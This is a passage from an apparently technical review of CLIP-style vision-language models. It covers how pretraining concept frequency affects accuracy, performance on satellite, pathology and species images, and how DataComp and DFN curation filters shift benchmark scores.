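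$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + d^2/n}}$$

With illustrative values of $b = 6$, $s = 1$ and $d = 25$ points, $r$ is about 0.23 for single classes ($n = 1$), so frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For bins of 100 classes, $r$ is about 0.92. The slope is 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency in both cases, but a developer can infer little from it about how the model will do on one particular class.

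Wen and colleagues' own plots fit this explanation. When they averaged classes in bins, the rare ones did worse, but results varied widely within each bin. They still doubt that imbalance is the main cause of CLIP's failures on ImageNet. Some ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly impossible to tell apart, and more pictures would not help. For models trained on at least 400 million pairs, they found that a failing class is usually well separated from most others and confused with a few close neighbours.

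The two groups also tested different concepts. Wen and colleagues report their main results on ImageNet, while Udandarao and colleagues pooled 17 classification sets, including several of birds, flowers and aircraft. When Wen and colleagues extended their analysis to other test sets, large CLIP models stayed robust on most of them, but the link between frequency and accuracy was stronger for bird species, flowers and satellite images. Wen and colleagues suggest that such pictures are relatively rare on the web and too different from other pictures for training on those to help. Frequency therefore seems to matter most for the kinds of subjects that web datasets tend to leave out.

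### Experiments that change the frequencies

An experiment to isolate the effect of frequency would start with a dataset that has no pictures of a concept, add a chosen number of them, train a model, and repeat with other numbers. Verma and colleagues estimate that doing this with an image generator would cost about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 available pictures.

Verma and colleagues used existing Stable Diffusion models to compare hundreds of people and art styles that occur at different frequencies in LAION. They looked for the number of pictures at which the models begin to imitate a person or style recognisably, and found it was 200 to 600, depending on the subject and the model. This estimate assumes that concepts from the same field are equally easy to learn from the same number of pictures. Verma and colleagues found that this held for their faces and art styles, but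 it plainly fails for a potter's wheel and a curly-coated retriever.

Wen and colleagues changed the class frequencies directly, at a small scale. They made several training sets of about 450,000 LAION pairs. One matched the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions, and the others kept the web's much greater imbalance. Models trained on the more imbalanced sets were more biased towards frequent classes.

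In a more extreme version of the experiment, the rare classes of ImageNet-Captions had only one picture each, or none. CLIP models trained from scratch failed on those classes. Using a frozen text encoder from a pretrained CLIP model restored much of the accuracy, even on classes with no pictures. That encoder had already learned the names from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, so the method still depends on a lot of data. But the result suggests that a model needs fewer pictures of a rare thing if it already represents the name well.

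These experiments show that frequency itself affects accuracy, at least in training sets of half a million pairs. At LAION's scale, the nearest equivalents are methods that change how often a model trains on rare pairs. Papers on these methods, such as *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), use Let It Wag! as a test.

### Follow-up studies

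Later work has looked for the same pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. *From Head to Tail* (2025) counted the nouns and visible objects in such a model's training data and found that the rarer ones accounted for most of the errors on two benchmarks. Most distinct nouns are rare, so this result depends partly on the cutoff between common and rare.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL with equal numbers of examples of each emotion. It compared their scores on each emotion with how often its name appears in English and Chinese books, and reports a link in both languages. The evidence is indirect because the models' training data is undisclosed, and word counts in books only stand in for it. The link could also arise because the emotions people write about most are the easiest to see in a face.

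Other studies cover combinations of concepts. A model may have trained on many pictures of brooms and many of submarines, but none with both. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on pictures whose objects never occurred together in the training set. The models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations when finding the right picture for a caption, but slightly worse when finding the right caption for a picture.

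Wiedemer and colleagues found that a model's success on a new combination of objects depended on how often each object had appeared separately. They predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product. If one object has a million image-text pairs and the other has 100, the mean is 10,000. Multiplying either object's pairs by ten would raise the mean equally, but that takes 9 million new pairs for the common object and only 900 for the rare one. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects limit performance and that dataset builders should balance objects when they select data.

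Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations matter even for common words. They scored each pair of words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose "broom" occurs in one caption in 1,000 and "kitchen" in one in 100. By chance they would share one caption in 100,000. If they actually share one in 10,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, its natural log, is about 2.3. A pair that shares captions less often than chance predicts has a negative PMI. PMI divides out the frequency of each word, so it does not simply pick out rare things.

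Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each with one object from ImageNet and one other thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. With a much larger model, the gap shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs less well, although Qu and Xie judged its pictures realistic. To avoid this problem, they also pasted a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. This experiment intervened on the test pictures and left the training data unchanged. Training the model further on pasted pictures cut the gap to 1 point on new ones, but barely changed how accuracy depended on PMI in the generated pictures.

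The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right picture was among the first ten results, and such a lenient measure could easily hide a 10-point loss. Qu and Xie also used only words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M. Neither study tested a rare object in an unusual setting, such as a night snake on a kitchen floor, where both effects would probably lower accuracy.

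## How well do web-trained models handle medicine, biology and satellite images?

Web-trained models can usually identify the general subject of a specialist image, such as a bird or a tissue slide, but are much worse at identifying the exact species or diagnosis. How much worse depends on the field and the test. A score is meaningful only relative to chance, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% on a test with two equally common classes and 10% with ten.

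### CLIP's weak tests in 2021

OpenAI itself reported the first poor results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists satellite scenes, tumours in lymph nodes, traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car among the tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was weak. The table gives scores for one of the larger CLIP models, ViT-L/14, and for a linear probe on the same model's image vectors. The last column gives probe scores for most sizes of EfficientNet, a family of classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs without captions.

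| Test | Chance | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, probe | EfficientNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite land use (EuroSAT, 10 classes) | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% | about 97% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45, 45 classes) | 2.2% | 71.6% | 94.1% | 84–87% |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon, 2 classes) | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% | 83–85% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 2.3% | 50.3% | 92.5% | 76–81% |
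| Distance to the nearest car (4 classes) | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% | 70–76% |
| Counting objects (8 classes) | 12.5% | 24.3% | 57.8% | 43–52% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.1% | 75.3% | 83.9% | trained on it |

Zero-shot CLIP did slightly worse than guessing at estimating distance. At detecting tumours, it did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a smaller version scored 48.1%. On satellite scenes and traffic signs, it did far better than chance but scored about 40 points below a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. On ImageNet, the gap was 9 points.

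On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP given only the class names did worse than a classifier trained on one labelled picture per class. On ImageNet, it matched a classifier trained on about 16 per class. OpenAI's researchers add that some of these tests may be unfair, because almost nobody can find a tumour in lymph-node tissue without being taught. Untrained people can, however, count, read traffic signs and classify satellite images.

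### Missing names, pictures and distinctions

The probe scores for EuroSAT and the traffic signs are high, so the image vectors contain the information and the class names are the weak point. EuroSAT's classes include "annual crop" and "permanent crop", which few people would write under a picture. The traffic-sign dataset came without written names, so OpenAI's researchers had to write them, and different wording might have noticeably changed the score.

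A high probe score doesn't show that web captions taught the model anything about the subject, though. EfficientNet reached about 97% on EuroSAT with no captions at all, probably because colour and texture are enough to tell a forest from a lake. CLIP's lead over EfficientNet is more informative. CLIP's probe scored 7 to 10 points higher on aerial scenes and at least 11 points higher on traffic signs, so its training pairs evidently included useful pictures of both. On tumours it scored only about one to three points higher, so 400 million web pairs had taught CLIP's image encoder little more about tumour tissue than EfficientNet learned from everyday photographs.

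That points to missing pictures or missing distinctions, and training on pathology images can help. *THUNDER* (2025), which compares 23 image encoders on tissue images, reports that those trained on pathology often outperform those trained on natural images, although the gaps are smaller with a linear probe than with a simple nearest-neighbour test. Image-text pairs from experts can also teach a model the names of what the images show. For MedSigLIP, a contrastive model that Google trained on medical images, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes only a modest gain from a probe over zero-shot classification on tissue slides.

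Judging the distance to a car is a different kind of failure, because pictures of cars are among the most common on the web but their captions hardly ever say how far away the car is. CLIP's probe scored 5 to 11 points below EfficientNet's on this task, as one would expect if training on captions had led CLIP's encoder to discard a detail that captions leave out. The networks also differ in size and design, so the gap supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

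### Satellite and aerial scenes since CLIP

Newer general models are only slightly better at this. Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Templates*, tested four families of general contrastive models on 12 remote-sensing datasets, using prompts such as "an overhead image of a {class}". These are the results for the larger versions, with GeoRSCLIP, a model adapted to satellite images, for comparison:

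| Model | Average of 12 sets (chance about 5%) | EuroSAT (10%) | RESISC45 (2.2%) | WHU-RS19 (5.3%) | RSICB128 (2.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.4% | 63.3% | 71.6% | 85.5% | 40.2% |
| SigLIP | 63.1% | 52.8% | 69.3% | 90.7% | 30.3% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 68.6% | 60.8% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 39.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 68.3% | 54.5% | 75.0% | 93.0% | 39.8% |
| GeoRSCLIP (specialist) | 71.3% | 64.3% | 73.9% | 94.1% | 41.4% |

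SigLIP 2 scores 7.5 points higher than the 2021 model on WHU-RS19 but 8.8 points lower on EuroSAT. WHU-RS19 consists of sharp Google Earth images of places with everyday names, such as airports and football fields. EuroSAT consists of small, square Sentinel-2 images in which each pixel covers ten metres. Progress on web benchmarks seems to carry over much better to overhead images that resemble ordinary aerial photographs than to other overhead images.

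Part of the remaining error comes from how names and pictures line up. Baltzi and colleagues reduced it without any labels by subtracting the average image vector $\mu$ of the whole test set from each image vector $z$. For a class with text vector $t_c$, the score becomes

$$(z - \mu)\cdot t_c = z\cdot t_c - \mu\cdot t_c$$

so each class loses the amount by which its name matches the average picture in the set. If "forest" fits every overhead picture fairly well, it no longer wins by default. The correction raised the 12-set average from 68.3% to 70.0% for SigLIP 2 and from 68.6% to 71.1% for MetaCLIP, but only from 66.4% to 66.7% for CLIP. It would probably do less well on a real survey in which most pictures do show forest, because the average picture would then look like the commonest class.

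Longer descriptions written by a language model lowered CLIP's average to 63.7%. After the correction, the same descriptions gave 68.5%, better than the plain prompts. Baltzi and colleagues suggest that the extra detail adds noise to the text vectors, which the subtraction partly offsets.

No one seems to have published independent scores on expert images for MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, two of the strongest recent general encoders. Outside remote sensing, the best recent evidence comes from multimodal assistants, which give written answers to questions about images. Their developers train them on much more than web captions, so their results are weaker evidence about the image-text datasets.

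### Latin names, English names and species

Latin names are the clearest case of a missing name. On the bird photographs described earlier, English names raised accuracy elevenfold. Parashar and colleagues repeated the test on 810 species of many kinds, and there the English names helped much less. The larger of their two models rose from 9.2% to 20.2% (chance 0.12%). The results by group, for the smaller model, show why:

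| Group | Species in the test | Latin names | English names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 14 | 20.0% | 61.4% |
| Birds | 59 | 6.1% | 37.6% |
| Reptiles | 19 | 4.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 45 | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Insects | 264 | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Plants | 336 | 10.8% | 9.4% |

For mammals and birds, the pictures were evidently in the training data under their English names. For insects, using the English name roughly tripled accuracy, but the model still got nine pictures in ten wrong. Either LAION-400M has too few insect pictures, or its captions say "beetle" where an expert would name the species. A probe could help tell which, but Parashar and colleagues did not run one. Missing names are only a small part of the problem, because 781 of the 810 species appear in LAION's captions under their Latin or English name. Plants are the exception, and about 65% of their Latin names are in LAION-400M.

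*Species196* (2023) reports the same pattern for a set of mostly invasive species, with common names giving the best zero-shot accuracy.

Assistants have to produce a name themselves, which is harder than picking one from a list. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 open assistants to classify 100,000 pictures from ten groups of organisms at several levels. Because half the pictures show animals with backbones or their close relatives, a model that always gave the commonest answer would be right half the time on phylum, the broadest level. This floor is a stricter baseline than random guessing:

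| Level | Always the commonest answer | Average of 18 assistants | BioCLIP 2 (specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 50.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Class | 10.0% | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Family | 6.0% | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 3.5% | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 0.1% | 12.3% | 54.4% |
| Common name | 1.1% | 3.9% | 50.0% |

The best assistant reached 26.9% on scientific names. BioCLIP 2 has an advantage over the assistants because its developers trained it on the collection that supplied these pictures, and because it picks from a list of names while the assistants answer without one.

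Assistants did better with scientific names than with common ones, while CLIP does the reverse. The scoring probably explains the difference. A species has one accepted scientific name, and Rayeed and colleagues also offer a score that accepts scientific synonyms. But the same hare can be called a "mountain hare" or a "blue hare", and exact matching accepts only the recorded common name. CLIP avoids this problem because the tester supplies the names it chooses from.

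The same assistants scored 64.5% when choosing from four common names (chance is 25%). Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it, which probably overstates what the models know. The three wrong options were drawn at random from the same taxonomic class, so a picture of a beetle might appear with the names of a moth, a fly and a wasp, and a model could pick the right name just by recognizing a beetle.

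Counting was still weak. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the stronger assistants, gave the exact count in 41.7% of pictures of two to ten animals, compared with 94.9% for two to ten everyday objects on another benchmark. Random guessing among the nine possible counts would be right about 11% of the time.

### Wildlife cameras

Conservation biologists mostly work with pictures from automatic cameras, which photograph whatever walks past, often at night or half out of the frame. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) used both these pictures and clean photographs to test assistants small enough to run on a device in the field. There were 96 species to choose from, so chance was about 1%. The accuracy of the best assistant, Qwen3-VL 8B, fell from 56.5% on clean photographs to 34.2% on automatic-camera pictures. BioCLIP, the predecessor of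 BioCLIP 2, fell from 89.0% to 71.0%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to poor image quality and not to a weakness of general models, because the two drops are similar (22 and 18 points). I expect image quality matters, since even an expert struggles with a blurred flank in the dark. But the comparison can't settle whether it explains the drops, because BioCLIP may also have trained on few such pictures. The drops are also less similar in relative terms, since the general model lost about 39% of its accuracy and BioCLIP about 20%.

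Results for individual species better show why the models fail. Accuracy was 3.1% on the mule deer, which the models confused with a close relative, so they recognized it as a deer but couldn't tell the two species apart. Accuracy was 17.1% on the aardvark, which looks like no other animal. The wrong answers were scattered over unrelated animals, so the models seem to have barely learned what an aardvark looks like.

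When the assistants had no list to choose from, 5.9 to 9.6% of their answers were well-formed Latin names of species that don't exist.

### Pathology and radiology

The strongest commercial assistants now do far better than chance on pathology. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws 436 cases from a hospital's teaching library and 800 from published atlases. Each case has several images of stained tissue, usually with a line naming the organ. The model picks one of ten diagnoses, and the wrong options include the diseases doctors most often confuse with the right one.

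On the teaching cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 78.3% of the time (chance 10%), and the best of 28 open models reached 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues also asked each question ten times with the options in a different order and counted a case only if all ten answers were right, which would almost never happen by guessing. No commercial model scored above 61.7% on this measure and no open model above 17.9%, which means many of the open models' correct answers depended on the order of the options.

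The second test set included 453 diseases that the teaching library lacked. These are presumably rarer on average, because the library follows the curriculum for trainee pathologists. The commercial models were 11.4 points worse at naming these diseases without options than at naming the ones in both sets, but no worse at choosing them from ten options. The species result was similar, but the wrong options here were close look-alikes, so this is better evidence that the models can recognize more diseases than they can name.

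In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models judged whether statements about the tissue were true. The commercial models were right 83.2 to 93.2% of the time (chance 50%), and they still scored 63.7 to 83.0% with the images removed. The images therefore added 10 to 20 points, much less than the models' margin over chance. For the 28 open models, the median gain from the images was 3.4 points.

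Some errors matter more than others. The commercial models missed 10 to 34% of the malignant or pre-invasive cases, calling them benign or not a tumour. Guessing would miss about half. The images were hand-picked for teaching, so a whole slide from an unselected patient would be harder.

There is less evidence on radiology. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), which includes 679 radiology cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower on radiology than on any of seven other specialties. Radiology was Gemini 3 Pro's second-lowest score, after cancer. The radiology cases may simply have been harder. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain scans, found that assistants differed far less in recognising basic facts about a scan, such as its type, than in diagnosing the disease. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026)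 describes GPT-5's accuracy as moderate on brain tumours and tissue slides, and considerably better than GPT-4o's on mammograms.

*Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context* (2025) found that adding a single labelled example to the prompt significantly improved the results of models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tissue and cell images. The models still generally did worse than small networks trained for each task, though they did better on blood cells. If one example is enough to raise the score, the model could already detect some of the visual differences but had not linked them to the right names.

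### Finding objects in specialist pictures

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, measured the same effect across many fields. They gathered 100 datasets in which a model has to draw a box around each object and label it. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It has no fixed chance level, but random boxes would score close to 0. GroundingDINO is a detector that searches a picture for whatever the text names:

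| Field | GroundingDINO, names only | GroundingDINO, trained on 10 examples per class | Gemini 2.5 Pro, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 | 8.4 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 | 9.7 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 | 3.5 |

With ten examples per class, the detector's score on industrial pictures rose from low to nearly its score on plants and animals. Its visual features were evidently good enough, but names such as "soft plastic" had given it too little information. Its score on medical pictures also rose a great deal but remained the lowest, which suggests that both the names and the features were weak. Better medical results are possible with ten examples, however. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 42.8 on the medical ones, compared with 23.3 for GroundingDINO with ten examples.

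Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with labels that are hard to understand, such as scientific terms and acronyms like "DIP" and "MCP" (finger joints). The low zero-shot scores therefore overstate how badly a detector would do with clearer names. Written instructions didn't fix the problem, at least in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over all 100 datasets fell from 13.3 to 6.1 when it received descriptions of the classes instead of just the names.

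### Where web pictures are enough

Web-trained models do well in an expert field when many people photograph the subject for their own reasons and write its name next to the picture. OpenAI's 2021 experiments include a fairly direct test of this. The researchers trained the same small model on 15 million captioned Flickr photos and on an equally large sample of CLIP's own web dataset:

| Test | Chance | Zero-shot, Flickr | Zero-shot, web sample | Probe, Flickr | Probe, web sample |
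|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (500) | 0.2% | 19.9% | 4.5% | 47.4% | 35.3% |
| Flowers (102) | 1.0% | 48.6% | 21.7% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Car models (196) | 0.5% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 31.4% | 50.3% |

Averaged over all the tests, the Flickr model and the web-sample model were practically equal. On birds, the Flickr model was better both zero-shot and with a probe, so Flickr supplied more bird pictures as well as more bird names. On flowers, the probe was already close to 90% with the web sample and gained under five points with Flickr, while zero-shot accuracy more than doubled, so Flickr mainly added the names. On cars, the web-sample model was better, presumably because dealers and car magazines put far more captioned car photos on the wider web than hobby photographers put on Flickr.

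The same explanation fits the mammals in Parashar and colleagues' test. It also fits the Google Earth scenes, since people often post aerial pictures of airports and stadiums and name them. It may apply to commercial assistants' results on textbook pathology too, as many teaching images are public, but the developers don't disclose their training data. It fits insects less well, because although plenty of people photograph them, identifying the species often takes a specialist, and many species have no English name to put in a caption.

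## How far do curation choices decide which tasks a model can do?

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their training data, which was Flickr photos for one and a web sample for the other. The difference in data made one model better at birds and the other better at cars. Researchers have since run hundreds of such experiments, many on one shared benchmark. A different filter can change a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by several points, and the same change may lower its scores elsewhere. On a few tests, no filter has made any difference.

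### One pool, one training recipe, 38 tests

In DataComp, a contest Gadre and colleagues built around CommonPool, every team uses the same model and training code and competes on the data, whereas most machine learning contests fix the data and compare models. Teams choose a subset of CommonPool or, in a separate track, bring data from elsewhere, and the resulting model is evaluated on 38 zero-shot tests.

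The benchmark fixes the number of pairs the model processes in training, counting repeats, but leaves each team to decide how many pairs to discard. With a budget of 12.8 billion, the model processes each pair twice if the team keeps 6.4 billion and four times if it keeps 3.2 billion.

The smallest of the four scales has a pool of 12.8 million pairs, and training takes about four hours on one GPU. The largest has 12.8 billion pairs and takes 81 hours on 512 GPUs. Filters rank similarly across scales (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), so a small laboratory can learn something useful about very large datasets.

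How strict a filter should be depends on how long the model trains. At the smallest scale, training on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score gave 5.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.5% for the whole pool. When Gadre and colleagues trained ten times as long, the whole pool did better, with 10.2% compared with 8.8% for the filtered set. By the end of that longer run, the model had trained on each of the 3.8 million filtered pairs about 33 times.

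Images keep disappearing from the web, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the later team has rerun the earlier filters. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports rerunning them on the 99.6 million pairs still available out of the 128 million at the second scale.

### The best filter depends on the test

The table gives results at the 12.8-billion scale, all with the same ViT-L/14 model. Retrieval means finding the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption. The retrieval column averages two such tests and a third that involves associating words with pictures. VTAB is a group of 13 tests, including satellite scenes, tumour tissue and counting, so it comes closest to the expert subjects.

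| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | VTAB | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule (CLIP score and English text) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and picture resembles ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

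The last filter is better for a classifier and LAION's rule is better for a search engine, probably because LAION's rule requires English text. Gadre and colleagues also trained a model on the top 30% of pairs by the smaller CLIP model's score, which is almost exactly LAION's rule without the language test. That model scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 59.9% on retrieval. So requiring English text lowered the ImageNet score by 0.9 points and raised the retrieval score by 2.1 points, and the retrieval captions are in English.

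Pouget and colleagues found a similar advantage for English-only data on COCO, a standard retrieval test. Their English-only model picked the right caption for 59.3% of the pictures, compared with 54.0% for the model trained on translated global data. The order of training also mattered. Models trained on global data and then briefly on English pairs matched or beat the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO, and did better on tests with pictures from many countries. English-only models stayed behind on those tests even after further training on global data.

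Adding data can also help one task and hurt another. Gadre and colleagues took the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores and added pairs from Conceptual 12M, Flickr, Reddit and the photo agency Shutterstock. The additions were less than 1% of the size of the original pool, and the team repeated them six times. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, retrieval fell from 58.8% to 55.2%, and the average barely changed.

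### How the image filter builds ImageNet into the data

The image filter behind DataComp-1B keeps a group of similar pictures only if at least one ImageNet training photograph falls in it. The filter does not check whether the pictures are sharp or the captions correct. ImageNet has no class of tissue slides, so even a well-described group of them is dropped unless an ImageNet photograph falls in it. In the pool of 128 million pairs, 47.8 million had English captions that were long enough, and the image filter kept 29.2 million of these and dropped the other 39%.

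The resulting gains are largest on ImageNet. At the 128-million scale, adding the image filter to a filter that keeps the top 30% by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 29.7%, but the average stayed at 32.8% and retrieval fell from 25.1% to 23.1%. At the largest scale every score rose, but ImageNet gained 2.8 points and VTAB only 0.9.

Gadre and colleagues also tried a broader reference set, ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million photographs. At the 128-million scale, using the image filter alone gave 23.8% on ImageNet with this set and 26.8% with the usual 1,000 classes. The average over all the tests was 31.2% for both, so the narrower set improved the ImageNet score but not the average.

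This may partly explain DataComp-1B's large lead on Let It Wag!, the test of rare classes. Many of those classes are birds and snakes, which are also common in ImageNet. The lead is weaker evidence of performance on rare subjects that don't resemble anything in ImageNet.

### What a correlation of 0.99 hides

The 0.99 correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average of the 38 tests covers models that range from near zero to 79% on ImageNet. Across that range, more computing and better data raise almost every score. ImageNet accuracy is a less reliable guide for choosing between models with similar scores. At the 128-million scale, adding the image filter to filtering by the smaller CLIP model's scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 28.5% to 30.5% but lowered the 38-test average from 33.8% to 32.8%.

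On five of the tests, every model performed close to random guessing with every filter. Two involve counting objects or judging distance in computer-drawn scenes, one involves judging the distance to the nearest car, and two involve detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. Gadre and colleagues kept these tests in the average because leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of filters.

These failures suggest that filtering cannot teach a model to count objects or name tumours if hardly any captions in the pool do so. Class names may also be part of the problem, since a probe on CLIP's image vectors did much better on tumours than zero-shot classification from class names.

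Filtering didn't close the income gap on Dollar Street either, since the models with higher average accuracy had a wider gap. A model fine-tuned on Dollar Street's pictures did better than any of them. In contrast, on GeoDE, which has everyday objects from six world regions, accuracy rose in all regions together.

### Giving every concept equal weight

Gadre and colleagues also tested whether a flatter mix of concepts would help. They searched captions for the names of ImageNet-21K's classes and drew pair $i$ with a probability proportional to

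$$\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j \in T_i} N_j^{\,\alpha - 1}$$

where $T_i$ is the set of concepts its caption mentions and $N_j$ is the number of pairs that mention concept $j$. With $\alpha = 1$, every such pair is equally likely. With $\alpha = 0$, a pair about a concept with 100 times as many pairs is a hundredth as likely, so each concept gets roughly the same share. They discarded any pair after 100 repeats.

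At the 128-million scale, accuracy fell as the mix became flatter:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural mix) | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 (equal shares) | 13.6% | 20.9% |

A version based on the pictures did even worse. Gadre and colleagues ran an object detector over the pool and drew equal numbers of pairs for each of 1,203 kinds of object. ImageNet accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 17.6% with no filter, and the training loss diverged. They suspect that pairs from the rare classes were repeated so often that a batch contained several copies of the same one, which would make the loss push a picture away from its own caption. They don't report scores for the rare classes, so accuracy on those may have risen while the averages fell.

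### A better classifier is not always a better filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered training data. They filtered DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs with many different CLIP models, trained a new model on each selection, and compared the new models' accuracy. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP worked just as well.

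The quality of the filter's own training data did matter. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs, beginning with Conceptual 12M and replacing more and more of it with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but as soon as a small share of the pairs was unfiltered, the data they selected became only slightly better than the raw pool and stayed that way.

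This seems to conflict with the self-filtering result, in which a model trained on raw data chose pairs about as well as OpenAI's CLIP did. But the gains were under a point, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept the whole pool in training, so poor choices did less harm.

Fang and colleagues then built the best filter they could. They trained one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models on 357 million pairs with captions that people had checked, then tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, another retrieval test. They used this filter to select the top 15% of CommonPool and called the resulting dataset DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 64.9% on retrieval, compared with 79.2% and 60.8% for one trained on DataComp-1B. On VTAB the gain was much smaller, from 65.2% to 65.6%.

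The last tuning step again built the tests into the data. Fang and colleagues trained a smaller model, ViT-B/16, on the selections made before and after it:

| Filter | ImageNet | Retrieval | VTAB | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 72.9% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| After tuning on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k | 76.2% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 60.9% |

The filter improved the scores it had been tuned for, and the other tests lost slightly more than those gained.

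The checked pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A model trained on all 357 million of them plus a set selected by OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.4% on ImageNet, 4 points less than one trained on DFN-2B alone. Adding the pairs to DFN-2B barely changed the score. A filter trained on carefully checked pairs from an expert field might find more of that field's pictures, but only if the pool contains them.

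### Filters fitted to the tests, 2025 and 2026

Newer methods fit the filter to the tests more directly. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) uses the training sets of the tasks the final model will be tested on to learn which pairs to keep. It reached 40.1% on ImageNet at the 128-million scale, compared with 37.1% for Fang and colleagues' filter. The method combines several existing filters and gives a large weight to a classifier that checks only whether a picture looks like ImageNet's. Used alone, that classifier selects worse data than the CLIP score does.

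Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had coding agents do all the curation. An agent inspects the pool, writes a filter, trains a model on the filtered data with fixed code, gets the test scores and revises the filter, usually for ten rounds. On DataComp's smallest scale, Claude Code's filter clearly beat keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, averaged over the 38 tests. Most of the study concerned a different task, choosing examples that teach an assistant to answer questions about pictures. On that task, the agents mainly adjusted proportions and thresholds and seldom tried a new kind of filter.

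Part of the gain may come from fitting the tests, because the agents revise their filters using the same scores that measure the result. Keeping pictures of rare beetles also barely raises an agent's average benchmark score.

Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, selected data for a different skill, recognising how the things in a picture relate to each other. They first trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, keeping between 50% and 100% of the pairs by CLIP score. Keeping 60% worked best for ImageNet, 70% for finding a picture from its caption, and 80% for finding a caption from its picture. The exact percentages mean little because these are single runs with small differences (ImageNet accuracy was between 7.4% and 7.6%).

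They then dropped the lowest-scoring 30% and ranked the rest in a new way. For each phrase in a caption, they replaced the main noun with a made-up word that takes up the same number of tokens, and measured how far the CLIP score $s$ fell:

$$\Delta_j = s(I, T) - s(I, \tilde{T}_j)$$

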